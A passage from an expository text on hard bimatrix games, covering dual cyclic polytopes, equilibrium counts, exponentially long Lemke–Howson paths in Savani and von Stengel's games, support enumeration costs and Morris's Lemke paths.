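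For example, a vertex of P may have a string made up of the blocks 00, 11 and 0110. Its partner must have exactly the labels it lacks, so we exchange 0s and 1s, which gives the blocks 11, 00 and 1001. Because the labels of Q are swapped in pairs, we also swap the two bits in each pair, which turns 1001 into 0110. The new string satisfies Gale evenness, so the partner exists.

The 6×6 game has 63 strings of this form. Another 13 vertices also have partners, and their strings begin with 10 and end with 01, with the same kinds of blocks in between. This gives 76 completely labeled pairs, one of which is the artificial equilibrium.

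The same labeling works for every even d. Its number of equilibria grows roughly like 2.4ᵈ, compared with 2.6ᵈ for the number of vertices.

| Size of game | Vertices of P | Equilibria with swapped labels | 2ᵈ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4×4 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| 6×6 | 112 | 75 | 63 |
| 8×8 | 660 | 383 | 255 |
| 10×10 | 4,004 | 2,003 | 1,023 |

*Geometry of the sets of Nash equilibria in mixed extensions* (Vujić, 2022) prints the matrices of the 6×6 game, whose payoffs range from −1,718,376 to 1,303,104. Vujić checked all 923 pairs of equal-sized supports by computer and documented the 75 that give equilibria.

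Only the case n = 5 then remained open. Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel (2025) proved in *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* that a nondegenerate 5×5 game has at most 31 equilibria, as Quint and Shubik had conjectured. Their proof uses the index, which is +1 or −1 for each equilibrium. Two equilibria have opposite indices if an edge of P joins their vertices. A triangular face can therefore contain at most two such vertices, because every two of its vertices are joined by an edge and there are only two signs.

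More generally, the vertices that belong to equilibria, including the origin, must form two groups of equal size, with no edge between vertices in the same group. The three authors computed the resulting limit for all 159,375 combinatorial types of five-dimensional polytopes with ten facets and the largest possible number of vertices. Polytopes with fewer vertices needed a separate argument. The conjecture is therefore true up to n = 5 and false from n = 6 onwards.

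*Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* (Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel, November 2026) extends the count to games that are not square. It shows that a 3×n game can have 2n + 1 equilibria if n is 3 or at least 5, in which case every vertex of P except the origin is part of an equilibrium. A 3×4 game, however, has at most 7 equilibria, and a 4×5 game has at most 17, even though its polytope P can have 27 vertices. If the number of rows stays fixed and the number of columns n grows, dual cyclic polytopes with swapped labels give nearly the largest possible number of equilibria, since only a fraction of order 1/n of the vertices of P have no partner.

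They also prove that no other labeling of the same two polytopes gives a 6×6 game with more than 75 equilibria. It is not known whether other polytopes could give more. The number of vertices alone would allow up to 111, but they conjecture that 75 is the maximum.

### From many equilibria to long paths

Each pair of vertices on a Lemke–Howson path lacks at most one label, so it is almost an equilibrium. Polytopes on which many vertices can form such pairs are therefore good candidates for long paths. They also need many vertices overall, since the number of vertices limits the length of a path.

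A polytope with many vertices does not always make Lemke–Howson slow, though. The n-dimensional cube has 2ⁿ vertices, but Lemke–Howson solves one family of games built from cubes in 2n moves. The bottom row of the table of cubes gives the labels for the 3×3 case.

Having many equilibria doesn't help either. In the 6×6 game with 75 equilibria, the 76 completely labeled pairs are the ends of 38 paths for each missing label, and the algorithm follows only the one that starts at (0, 0). A game with a single equilibrium has only one path for each missing label, and that path can be much longer. Savani and von Stengel therefore keep the dual cyclic polytopes but pair up the labels of Q differently, so that only one equilibrium remains.

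## Why is every Lemke–Howson path exponentially long in the square games?

Savani and von Stengel presented their square games at a conference in 2004 and published the full proofs in 2006. There is one game Γ(d,d) for every even d. Both of its polytopes are dual cyclic, with dimension d and 2d facets, which leaves only the facet labels to choose. Each vertex of either polytope is represented by a bitstring of length 2d that has d ones and satisfies Gale evenness.

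Facet k of P has label k. Facet k of Q has label l′(k), where

l′(k) = k for k = 1 and k = d,
l′(k) = k + (−1)ᵏ for 2 ≤ k ≤ d − 1,
l′(k) = k − (−1)ᵏ for d + 1 ≤ k ≤ 2d.

This rule leaves 1 and d alone and swaps neighbors everywhere else.

| d | Labels of the facets of Q, in order |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 2, 4, 6, 5, 8, 7 |
| 6 | 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, 6, 8, 7, 10, 9, 12, 11 |

The 6×6 game with 75 equilibria has swapped pairs throughout. Γ(6,6) has the same labels in the second half, but the pairs in the first half are shifted by one place, which leaves 1 and 6 unpaired. With this change, only one equilibrium remains.

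### The only equilibrium

We write a vertex pair as (u, v), where u is a vertex of P and v is a vertex of Q. The artificial equilibrium is (1ᵈ0ᵈ, 0ᵈ1ᵈ), since u has the labels 1 to d and v has the labels d+1 to 2d. Savani and von Stengel prove that the only other completely labeled pair is (0ᵈ1ᵈ, 1ᵈ0ᵈ).

In any completely labeled pair (u, v), label d is at position d in both polytopes, so exactly one of u and v has a 1 there. Suppose it is v, and consider the run of 1s in v that contains position d.

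1. If the run continues to position d+1, then v has label d+2, so u has a 0 at position d+2. It also has a 0 at position d. A single 1 between them would violate Gale evenness, so u has a 0 at position d+1 too. Therefore v must have label d+1, which is at position d+2 of Q, and the run continues to there. Repeating this shows that the run covers an even number of positions to the right of d.
2. The same argument works to the left, where the swapped pairs are d−1 and d−2, then d−3 and d−4, and so on down to 3 and 2. The run covers an even number of positions on this side as well, unless it reaches position 1.
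3. If the run stopped before both ends of the string, it would have odd length and lie between two 0s, which Gale evenness forbids. It can't reach the right end, because that would take d+1 ones and v has only d. It therefore reaches position 1 and fills positions 1 to d.

This gives v = 1ᵈ0ᵈ and u = 0ᵈ1ᵈ. If u has the 1 at position d instead, the same argument with P and Q exchanged gives u = 1ᵈ0ᵈ, which is the artificial equilibrium.

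In the pair (0ᵈ1ᵈ, 1ᵈ0ᵈ), no label comes from an unplayed strategy, so the equilibrium is completely mixed. Testing the full supports finds it immediately, but Lemke–Howson has to follow a path. All 2d of its paths lead from the artificial equilibrium to this one, but the paths differ in length.

### Four moves in the 2×2 game

For d = 2, the path with missing label 1 is short enough to trace by hand:

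(1100, 0011) → (0110, 0011) → (0110, 0110) → (0011, 0110) → (0011, 1100).

The first move drops label 1 from P. The 1 in position 1 jumps over position 2 to position 3 and picks up label 3. In Q, label 3 is at position 4, so the second move drops the last 1 of 0011, which jumps to position 2 and picks up label 2. The third move drops label 2 from P and picks up label 4. Label 4 is at position 3 of Q, so the fourth move takes the 1 there to position 1, which has the missing label.

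We already have payoffs for these two quadrilaterals. With the same labels on both, they gave a 2×2 game with three equilibria. Swapping the last two labels of Q swaps the two columns of player 1's payoff matrix, which gives this version of Γ(2,2):

| | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |
| **Row 2** | 3, −3 | −3, 3 |

Player 2's best response to row 1 is column 3, player 1's best response to column 3 is row 2, and from there the best responses lead to column 4 and back to row 1. The algorithm picks up the labels 3, 2, 4 and 1 in the same order. In the equilibrium, each player plays their first strategy with probability 3/4 and their second with probability 1/4.

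### Twenty moves in the 4×4 game

Savani prints the paths for several small games as bitstrings. For d = 4 and missing label 1, the path has 20 moves. In the table, each row after the first adds one move in P and one in Q.

| After move | Vertex of P | Vertex of Q | Labels picked up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11110000 | 00001111 | |
| 2 | 01111000 | 00011011 | 5, 4 |
| 4 | 01101100 | 00110011 | 6, 2 |
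| 6 | 00111100 | 01100011 | 4, 3 |
| 8 | 00011110 | 01100110 | 7, 5 |
| 10 | 00110110 | 00110110 | 3, 4 |
| 12 | 01100110 | 00011110 | 2, 6 |
| 14 | 01100011 | 00111100 | 8, 2 |
| 16 | 00110011 | 01101100 | 4, 3 |
| 18 | 00011011 | 01111000 | 5, 4 |
| 20 | 00001111 | 11110000 | 6, 1 |

The path picks up label 4 five times and drops it again each time. It visits 11 of the 20 vertices of P.

The table stays the same if we read it from the bottom up and exchange the two columns of bitstrings. This symmetry holds for every d. Renaming every label k as l′(k) exchanges the labels of P and Q. It also exchanges the artificial equilibrium with the real one and leaves label 1 unchanged. The path with missing label 1, followed backwards, is therefore the same path with the two polytopes exchanged.

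The path also comes close to its end early. After seven moves, the vertex of P is 00011110, and a single edge joins it to 00001111, the vertex of the equilibrium. But label 7 is now the duplicate, so the algorithm has to drop it from Q. The path in P then moves away from 00001111 and reaches it only in move 19.

### Copies of the shorter path

Moves 9 to 12 correspond to the four moves of the 2×2 game. After move 8, the strings are 00011110 and 01100110. Removing the first bit and the last three bits of each, then reading what is left backwards, gives 1100 and 0011, the start of the four-move path. The same operation on the next four vertex pairs gives the rest of that path.

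A copy like this works because a jump in a bitstring depends only on the run of 1s around it, so extra bits make no difference as long as no jump crosses them. With missing label 1, position 1 contains a 0 in both strings from the first move until the last, so no jump passes over it. No jump passes over the last position either, because such a jump would have to start or end at position 1. We can therefore insert fixed bits between the string's last and first positions. The fixed bits in P and Q must have different labels so that they don't add duplicates.

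In the 2×2 game, the path stops when it picks up label 1 in Q. At the corresponding point in the copy, the algorithm continues because of the swaps in l′. Position 1 of the 2×2 game has label 1 in both polytopes, but in the copy it becomes position 5, which has label 5 in P and label 6 in Q. The copy therefore begins when the algorithm drops label 5 and ends when it picks up label 6. Label 6 is not the missing label, and one of the fixed bits in P already has it, so the algorithm drops it from P and continues.

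The 20 moves contain the four-move path three times:

| Moves | What they trace |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | The whole four-move path |
| 5 | A connecting move |
| 6–7 | Two moves of the path |
| 8 | A connecting move |
| 9–12 | The whole path, with each string reversed |
| 13 | A connecting move |
| 14–15 | Two moves of the path |
| 16 | A connecting move |
| 17–20 | The whole path, with P and Q exchanged |

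The next move depends only on which label the two current vertices share, not on earlier moves or the distance to the equilibrium. So if the path enters the smaller problem again with different fixed bits around it, the algorithm has to work through that problem again from the start.

### The recursion

Savani and von Stengel turn this pattern into a proof for all even d. They use three paths in each dimension:

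- A(d) is the whole path with missing label 1.
- B(d) is the path with missing label 2d, without its first move and its last two moves.
- C(d) is the part of A(d) that remains after a copy of B(d) at the start.

A(d) begins with a copy of B(d) because the two paths start almost identically. With missing label 2d, the first move changes only the vertex of Q. It sets bit 1 to 1 and bit 2d−1 to 0, and these bits stay fixed throughout B(d). It also picks up label 1, so the next move drops label 1 from P. The path with missing label 1 also starts by dropping label 1 from P, and from there both paths make the same moves.

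The two paths separate at the end of B(d), where both must drop label 2d−1 from Q. With missing label 2d, the algorithm picks up label d and needs only one more move. With missing label 1, the two bits that differ make the 1 bit move to a different position, so the algorithm picks up label 2d−3 and begins a copy of A(d−2).

After that copy ends, the symmetry of A(d) makes the rest of the path a second copy of B(d), traversed backwards with P and Q exchanged. The copy of A(d−2) and this second copy of B(d) together make up C(d).

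B(d) starts with a copy of A(d−2). B(d) also has its own symmetry, since leaving out the bit for the missing label and reversing each string gives the same path backwards. The copy of A(d−2) ends with a copy of B(d−2), which lies exactly in the middle of B(d), so everything before this middle piece must appear again after it in mirror image. By the symmetry of A(d−2), the part before the middle piece is a copy of C(d−2).

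Let d = 2n, and let aₙ, bₙ and cₙ be the numbers of vertex pairs on A(d), B(d) and C(d). Counting vertex pairs is easier than counting moves, because the connecting moves then need no separate term:

aₙ = bₙ + cₙ,
cₙ = aₙ₋₁ + bₙ,
bₙ = aₙ₋₁ + cₙ₋₁.

For d = 2, the paths with missing labels 1 and 4 each have four moves and therefore five vertex pairs. The first path gives a₁ = 5. Leaving out three pairs on the second gives b₁ = 2, and so c₁ = 3.

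If the numbers are listed in the order b₁, c₁, a₁, b₂, c₂, a₂ and so on, the three equations make each number after the first two the sum of the two before it. The sequence is therefore 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55, 89, …, the Fibonacci numbers from 2 on. Path A(d) has aₙ − 1 moves, and the full path with missing label 2d has bₙ + 2 moves.

| d | bₙ | cₙ | aₙ | Moves, missing label 1 | Moves, missing label 2d |
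|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 13 | 21 | 20 | 10 |
| 6 | 34 | 55 | 89 | 88 | 36 |
| 8 | 144 | 233 | 377 | 376 | 146 |
| 10 | 610 | 987 | 1,597 | 1,596 | 612 |

In the 88-move path for d = 6, moves 1 to 33 trace B(6), moves 35 to 54 trace the 20-move path for d = 4, and moves 56 to 88 trace B(6) again. Moves 34 and 55 connect these three parts.

Combining the three equations gives aₙ = 3aₙ₋₁ + 2cₙ₋₁. Each path contains three copies of the previous one and two copies of a part that is more than half as long. Adding two strategies per player therefore makes the path about 4.24 times as long.

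### The other missing labels

Missing label 1 gives one of the longest paths, so a user could hope for a better first choice. Savani lists the lengths for every missing label in the games up to d = 10:

| d | Missing labels 1 to d | Missing labels d+1 to 2d |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| 4 | 20, 8, 8, 20 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| 6 | 88, 24, 24, 24, 24, 88 | 36, 36, 16, 16, 36, 36 |
| 8 | 376, 92, 92, 40, 40, 92, 92, 376 | 146, 146, 42, 42, 42, 42, 146, 146 |
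| 10 | 1596, 380, 380, 108, 108, 108, 108, 380, 380, 1596 | 612, 612, 152, 152, 68, 68, 152, 152, 612, 612 |

A better choice helps a lot, but the short paths grow exponentially too. Write L(d,k) for the number of moves with missing label k. For even k from 2 to d − 2,

L(d,k) = L(k,1) + L(d−k,1).

The path first solves a copy of Γ(k,k) and then a copy of Γ(d−k,d−k). For d = 4 and k = 2, both are copies of the 2×2 game:

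(11110000, 00001111) → four moves → (00110011, 11001100) → four moves → (00001111, 11110000).

The first four moves change only the two bits at each end of the strings, and the last four change only the four bits in the middle. After the first four moves, the pair has every label except 2. The first copy ends when the algorithm picks up the label at position 2 of Q, which is 3 under l′. Label 3 is a duplicate, and dropping it from P starts the second copy.

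The dimensions of the two copies add up to d, so one of them is at least d/2. For any even k, the path therefore includes the longest path of a game at least half as large. Odd labels don't give shorter paths, because L(d,k+1) = L(d,k) for these values of k. Renaming the labels by l′ turns label k into label k+1 and reverses the path without changing its length. Label d gives the same length as label 1 by symmetry.

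The paths are similar when the missing label is a column. For even k from 2 to d − 2, the path with missing label d+k consists of copies of B(k) and B(d−k+2), plus one move at each end. One of them has dimension at least d/2 + 1. Each remaining column label either pairs with one of these labels and has a path of the same length, or has a path as long as the one for label 2d.

The best missing label is therefore one that splits the problem as evenly as possible. If d is divisible by 4, label d/2 does this, and the path takes 2L(d/2,1) moves. For other even d greater than 2, label 3d/2 is best, and the path consists of two copies of a B path.

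### How fast the lengths grow

The n-th number in the sequence 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, …, counting from n = 0, is 1.17φⁿ rounded to the nearest whole number, where φ = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618 is the golden ratio. The numbers aₙ are every third term of this sequence, so the longest path in Γ(d,d) grows like φ^(3d/2) ≈ 2.06ᵈ. The shortest path consists of two pieces from games about half as large, so it grows like φ^(3d/4) ≈ 1.43ᵈ, the square root of the rate for the longest path.

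For d = 20, the algorithm takes 2,178,308 moves with the worst missing label and 3,192 with the best. A computer can make 3,192 moves almost instantly, but for d = 100 even the shortest path has about 11 quadrillion.

These results hold for even d. Adding one strategy per player that always yields a lower payoff than some other strategy turns a hard game of even size into one of the next odd size.

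Longer paths may be possible in other games. A Lemke–Howson path has fewer than twice as many moves as P has vertices, so *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025) uses about 2.598ⁿ as an upper bound on the algorithm's running time for n×n games. The worst case therefore grows exponentially in n, with a base between 2.06 and 2.60. The longest path in Γ(20,20) visits about 1.1 million of P's 40 million vertices, or less than 3 percent.

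Some of the other vertices belong to pairs on closed loops, which the algorithm never enters. Savani gives an example for d = 6 and missing label 1, a loop that returns to its start after eight moves.

### A 6×6 example

The following version of Γ(6,6), from Savani and von Stengel, has fairly small payoffs. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Col. 7 | Col. 8 | Col. 9 | Col. 10 | Col. 11 | Col. 12 |
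|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | −180, 72 | 72, 36 | −333, 17 | 297, −3 | −153, −36 | 270, −153 |
| **Row 2** | −30, −180 | 17, −81 | −33, −30 | 42, 20 | −3, 90 | 20, 270 |
| **Row 3** | −81, 297 | 36, 126 | −126, 42 | 126, −33 | −36, −126 | 90, −333 |
| **Row 4** | 90, −333 | −36, −126 | 126, −33 | −126, 42 | 36, 126 | −81, 297 |
| **Row 5** | 20, 270 | −3, 90 | 42, 20 | −33, −30 | 17, −81 | −30, −180 |
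| **Row 6** | 270, −153 | −153, −36 | 297, −3 | −333, 17 | 72, 36 | −180, 72 |

Lemke–Howson takes 88 moves on this game with missing label 1 and 16 with missing label 9. All the paths end at the same equilibrium:

x = (1, 5, 9, 9, 5, 1)/30,  y = (5, 1, 9, 9, 1, 5)/30.

Against x, column 8 gives player 2 an expected payoff of (36 − 405 + 1134 − 1134 + 450 − 36)/30 = 3/2, and the other five columns give the same. Each row also gives player 1 an expected payoff of 3/2 against y.

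The order of the rows matters a great deal. Rearranging the rows of player 1's payoff matrix in the order 3, 1, 5, 2, 6, 4 and leaving player 2's matrix unchanged gives a game with 75 equilibria. The two polytopes keep their shapes, and only the labels on Q change.

The payoffs are small because Savani and von Stengel used the trigonometric moment curve instead of the ordinary one. It consists of the points (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, cos 3t, sin 3t) and also produces cyclic polytopes. For twelve evenly spaced values of t, the first two coordinates give the corners of a regular 12-gon, the next two those of a hexagon, and the last two those of a square. At a suitable scale, they replaced these corners with nearby points that have small whole-number coordinates, such as (4, 1) and (3, 3). This preserved the combinatorial type of the polytope, and multiplying the payoffs by 18 removed the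 fractions.

Savani left open how to find such small numbers in higher dimensions. For small d, Ickstadt and colleagues find evidence that the coordinates on this curve need a number of digits proportional to d, much as on the ordinary moment curve. With fewer digits, the polytope no longer has the vertices that Gale evenness predicts.

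## How were the games made hard for support enumeration as well?

In Γ(100,100), even the shortest Lemke–Howson path has about 11 quadrillion moves, but support enumeration finds the only equilibrium in a single test if it starts with the full supports.

To hide which columns belong to an equilibrium, Savani and von Stengel apply their construction to games with twice as many columns as rows. The extra columns have to be useful in some equilibria. If each one always paid player 2 less than some other column, the equilibrium would stay the same, but a program could find the extra columns by comparing columns in pairs and delete them, leaving the original square game.

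### Twice as many columns

For even d, the game Γ(d,2d) has d rows and 2d columns. P and Q are dual cyclic polytopes of dimensions d and 2d, each with 3d facets. The labels follow the same rule as in the square games, with only 1 and d left unswapped. For d = 4, the labels of Q are 1, 3, 2, 4, 6, 5, 8, 7, 10, 9, 12, 11.

The artificial equilibrium is now (1ᵈ0²ᵈ, 0ᵈ1²ᵈ). For any other completely labeled pair (u, v), u still begins with d zeros and v with d ones, by the same argument as for the square games. Player 1 therefore plays every row in every equilibrium. Since the game is nondegenerate, player 2 plays exactly d of the 2d columns.

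The smallest case is easy to write out. These payoffs give a version of Γ(2,4):

| | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0, 6 | 1, 5 | 0, 3 | 1, 0 |
| **Row 2** | 1, 0 | 0, 3 | 1, 5 | 0, 6 |

As player 1 moves probability from row 1 to row 2, player 2's best response changes from column 3 to 4, then to 5, then to 6. Two columns tie when row 2 has probability 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. Each tie gives an equilibrium in which player 2 plays the two tied columns with equal probability, so player 2's equilibrium supports are {3, 4}, {4, 5} and {5, 6}.

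None of the other three pairs of columns gives an equilibrium. Player 1 prefers row 2 against both column 3 and column 5, and row 1 against both column 4 and column 6, so neither of these pairs can make player 1 indifferent between the rows. Columns 3 and 6 can, but when player 2 is indifferent between them, columns 4 and 5 give player 2 a higher payoff.

### The equilibrium supports

The last 2d bits of u form the string s, and the last 2d bits of v form the string t. A 1 in s marks a column that is a best response, and in equilibrium player 2 plays exactly these columns, so s describes player 2's support. In Γ(2,4), the three possible values of s are 1100, 0110 and 0011.

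Savani and von Stengel show that s always consists of the blocks 00, 11 and 0110, and that every such string with d ones gives an equilibrium. We can see why by cutting s and t into pairs of bits. As in the 6×6 game with 75 equilibria, the swapped labels mean that 00 in s goes with 11 in t, 11 with 00, 01 with 01, and 10 with 10.

Gale evenness determines how the mixed pairs 01 and 10 can occur. Read s from the left:

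1. The first mixed pair can't be 10. Its 1 would end a run of odd length, and u has a 0 on both sides of that run. The first mixed pair is therefore 01.
2. The next pair can't begin with 0, which would leave a single 1 between two 0s in u.
3. It can't be 11 either, because t would then have 0100, with a single 1 between two 0s in v. So it must be 10, which completes the block 0110.
4. The pair 01 can't be the last one. The final run in u would have length one and all the other runs would have even length, but u has an even number of 1s.

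The same argument applies again after each block 0110. Conversely, any string made of these blocks has only runs of even length, as does its partner t, so both satisfy Gale evenness.

For d = 4, the strings have eight bits and four 1s:

| Blocks | Equilibrium supports | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Two 11, two 00 | 11110000, 11001100, 11000011, 00111100, 00110011, 00001111 | 6 |
| One 0110, one 11, one 00 | 01101100, 01100011, 11011000, 00011011, 11000110, 00110110 | 6 |
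| Two 0110 | 01100110 | 1 |

Of the 70 ways to choose four of the eight columns, 13 give an equilibrium. For general d, a string with i blocks 0110 has d/2 − i blocks of each of the other two types. The blocks can appear in (d − i)! / (i! · ((d/2 − i)!)²) orders, and summing over i from 0 to d/2 gives the number of equilibria.

The first d columns form one equilibrium support and the last d columns form another, so every column belongs to at least one. No column is therefore always worse than some other column, which means there are no such columns to delete to shorten the search.

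The unswapped labels 1 and d matter here. If we swap all the labels in pairs, the same two polytopes for d = 4 give a game with 47 equilibria, by a formula of Ickstadt and colleagues. Some of those equilibria are in pure strategies, so a search that starts with the smallest supports finds one within 32 tests. Γ(4,8) has fewer equilibria, and none of them has a small support.

### The average number of tests

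Suppose first that the searcher knows that player 1 plays all d rows and that player 2 plays d columns. There are U = (2d choose d) candidate supports, of which E give an equilibrium, and the searcher tests them in random order. By the earlier formula, the expected number of tests is

(U − E)/(E + 1) + 1 = (U + 1)/(E + 1).

| d | Equilibria | Candidate supports | Average number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
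| 2 | 3 | 6 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 13 | 70 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 63 | 924 | 14.5 |
| 8 | 321 | 12,870 | 40.0 |
| 10 | 1,683 | 184,756 | 109.7 |
| 20 | 8,097,453 | about 138 billion | about 17,000 |

The number of equilibria grows roughly like 2.414ᵈ/√d, but the number of candidates grows like 4ᵈ/√d. A random search therefore needs about 0.7 × 1.66ᵈ tests on average to find an equilibrium. A game can have exponentially many equilibria and still be hard to search, because they can be an exponentially small share of the candidates. For d = 100, there are more than 10³⁷ equilibria, but finding one takes about 6 × 10²¹ tests on average.

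### Shuffling the columns

Most programs test supports in a fixed order. In Γ(d,2d) as constructed, the first d columns are an equilibrium support, so a program that starts with them finds an equilibrium at once. Savani and von Stengel therefore put the columns in random order. Every set of d columns then has the same probability of being an equilibrium support, E/U, which is about 1.44 × 0.6ᵈ.

They also argued that a failed test gives no useful information, even to a searcher who knows which supports were equilibria before the shuffle. A failure rules out the same number of column orders, E · (d!)² out of (2d)!, whichever set the searcher tests, so they concluded that every order of testing is equally good on average.

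Savani's thesis corrects this conclusion. After a failure, the remaining candidates are not always equally likely to succeed. In Γ(2,4), for example, a searcher could pick one column and test it with each of the other three. The search takes 2 tests on average if the chosen column forms an equilibrium support with only one other column, and 4/3 if it does so with two. Two columns are of each kind, so the overall average is 5/3, or about 1.67, slightly fewer than the 1.75 tests of a random order. Savani's own example, which uses a different order, averages 1.69.

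In other games the saving could matter more. Savani imagines a game in which the equilibrium supports are exactly the sets that contain one particular column. For any set of d columns, either the set or its complement contains that column, so two tests are always enough to find an equilibrium, however the columns are shuffled.

Savani thought it unlikely that a clever order could reduce the average for Γ(d,2d) to a polynomial number of tests, but left the question open. A short argument rules this out for any search that uses only the pass-or-fail result of each test. Every test before the first success fails, so until then the search follows a list of sets that could be fixed in advance. Each set on the list is an equilibrium support with probability E/U, so the first k tests all fail with probability at least 1 − k · E/U. Adding up these bounds for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, while they are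 positive, shows that the average number of tests is at least U/(2E).

Knowing the original supports can therefore save at most about half of the tests. For d = 20, the average is at least 8,500 tests, compared with 17,000 for a random order. This bound does not apply to a searcher who also studies the payoffs, because someone who knows the construction can use them to undo the shuffle.

### Searching without knowing the support size

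These averages favor the algorithm, because they assume that it tests only supports of the right size. A program that works from small supports to large ones must first reject every pair with fewer than d strategies per player. There are (3d choose d) − 1 pairs of equal-sized supports in total, and (2d choose d) of them have size d. The program therefore begins with

(3d choose d) − (2d choose d) − 1

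tests that cannot succeed. For d = 4 this is 495 − 70 − 1 = 424 tests, made up of 32 pairs of single strategies, 168 pairs of size two and 224 of size three. Only then does it reach the supports of size four, where about five more tests are enough on average. For d = 20, the program has to reject about 4.2 quadrillion smaller pairs first.

Testing support pairs of all sizes in random order takes (3d choose d)/(E + 1) tests on average, which is about 35 for d = 4 and 518 million for d = 20. A program that tests the largest supports first needs far fewer tests, because the largest possible size, d, is also the right one. It doesn't need to know anything about the construction to start there, so the lower averages in the table are realistic for it.

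### The Lemke–Howson paths stay long

Savani and von Stengel prove that Lemke–Howson reaches an equilibrium no sooner than in the square games, despite the large number of equilibria. If the missing label is a row or one of half the columns, the path is exactly as long as a path in Γ(d,d). If it is any other column, the path is one move longer than the longest path in Γ(d,d).

| Missing label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
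|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves in Γ(4,4) | 20 | 8 | 8 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | | | | |
| Moves in Γ(4,8) | 20 | 8 | 8 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 21 |

The lengths agree because Γ(d,2d) contains copies of Γ(d,d). For example, deleting the last d columns leaves a game with the same combinatorial structure as Γ(d,d). On each path that keeps its length, player 2 never uses a certain block of d columns, and these columns are never best responses. The block depends on the missing label.

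Written as bitstrings, such a path is a path of Γ(d,d) with d extra 0s in every string of P and d extra 1s in every string of Q. The extra bits usually go where no jump crosses them. Some jumps in Q cross the extra 1s, but they keep their direction because d is even, and only pass over more 1s.

If the missing label is one of the remaining columns, the algorithm first adds that column to the support and then follows a copy of the longest path in Γ(d,d).

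These copies also determine which equilibria the Lemke–Howson algorithm can reach. Its paths end only at equilibria that use the first j and the last d − j columns, for even j from 0 to d. For d = 4, these column supports are 11110000, 11000011 and 00001111, so the twelve paths lead to only 3 of the 13 equilibria. For d = 20, the 60 paths lead to 11 of the more than eight million equilibria.

Shuffling the columns renames the labels but does not change the set of path lengths, so the shortest path still grows like 1.43ᵈ. The average number of tests for support enumeration grows like 1.66ᵈ.

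## Can one polytope replace two in the construction?

The games Γ(d,d) and Γ(d,2d) each need two dual cyclic polytopes. Ten years before Savani and von Stengel presented these games, Walter Morris built exponentially long paths on a single dual cyclic polytope in *Lemke Paths on Simple Polytopes* (1994). Morris was motivated by the d-step conjecture from linear programming, not by games. The conjecture states that any two vertices of a d-dimensional polytope with 2d facets are at most d edges apart. Morris's paths also lead to hard games, but nobody noticed how until after the first hard games had appeared.

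### Morris's paths

For even m, Morris's polytope has dimension m and 2m facets, but only m labels, each on two facets. The first m facets have the labels 1 to m in order. The labels of the other m facets form a string σ, which is the reverse of 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, …, m, the first m labels of Q in Γ(m,m). For m = 6, the twelve labels are 123456 followed by 645231.

A vertex is completely labeled if its m facets have all m labels. Gale evenness allows only two such vertices, 1ᵐ0ᵐ and 0ᵐ1ᵐ. A Lemke path starts at 1ᵐ0ᵐ and follows the rules of the Lemke–Howson algorithm, except that only one vertex moves. If a move reaches a facet with a duplicate label, the next move leaves the other facet with that label.

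For m = 4, the labels are 12344231, and the path with missing label 1 has six moves:

| Move | Drops | New vertex | Picks up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 11110000 | |
| 1 | 1 | 01111000 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 01101100 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 00111100 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 00110110 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 00011110 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 00001111 | 1 |

Reading the vertices from the bottom up, with each string reversed, gives the same path.

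The path for m = 6 has 16 moves and contains this path twice. In moves 1 to 6, the bits in positions 2, 3, 11 and 12 stay fixed, and the other eight bits run through the strings in the table. Move 6 picks up label 2, which is not the missing label, so the path continues by dropping label 2. Moves 8 and 9 trace the two-move path for m = 2, and by symmetry moves 11 to 16 trace the six-move path again. Moves 7 and 10 connect the three parts.

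The same pattern holds for every larger m. If aₘ is the number of vertices on the path with missing label 1, then

aₘ = 2aₘ₋₂ + aₘ₋₄.

The sequence starts with a₂ = 3 and a₄ = 7, then continues 17, 41, 99, 239. Adding 2 to the dimension multiplies the length by about 1 + √2, so the length grows like (1+√2)^(m/2), or about 1.55ᵐ. This recurrence is simpler than the one for Γ(d,d), which needs three kinds of path.

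The two ends of the path are only m moves apart. Always dropping the leftmost 1 shifts the run of 1s to the right, one position at a time, until it reaches 0ᵐ1ᵐ. For m = 20 this takes 20 moves, while the Lemke path takes 8,118.

Savani lists the number of moves for every missing label:

| m | Missing labels 1 to m |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 2 |
| 4 | 6, 4, 4, 6 |
| 6 | 16, 8, 8, 8, 8, 16 |
| 8 | 40, 18, 18, 12, 12, 18, 18, 40 |
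| 10 | 98, 42, 42, 22, 22, 22, 22, 42, 42, 98 |

As in Γ(d,d), an even missing label k splits the path into two smaller ones, which are the paths with missing label 1 in dimensions k and m − k. For m = 10 and k = 4, their lengths are 6 and 16, so the whole path has length 22. The path is shortest when the missing label is m/2, but its length still grows like (1+√2)^(m/4), or about 1.25ᵐ.

### Why the symmetric games are easy

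A game is symmetric if it stays the same when the players exchange roles, so that the payoff matrices are C and Cᵀ. In a symmetric equilibrium, both players use the same mixed strategy.

Morris's polytope defines such a game. A change of coordinates moves the starting vertex to the origin and gives the polytope the form

{z : z ≥ 0, Cz ≤ **1**}.

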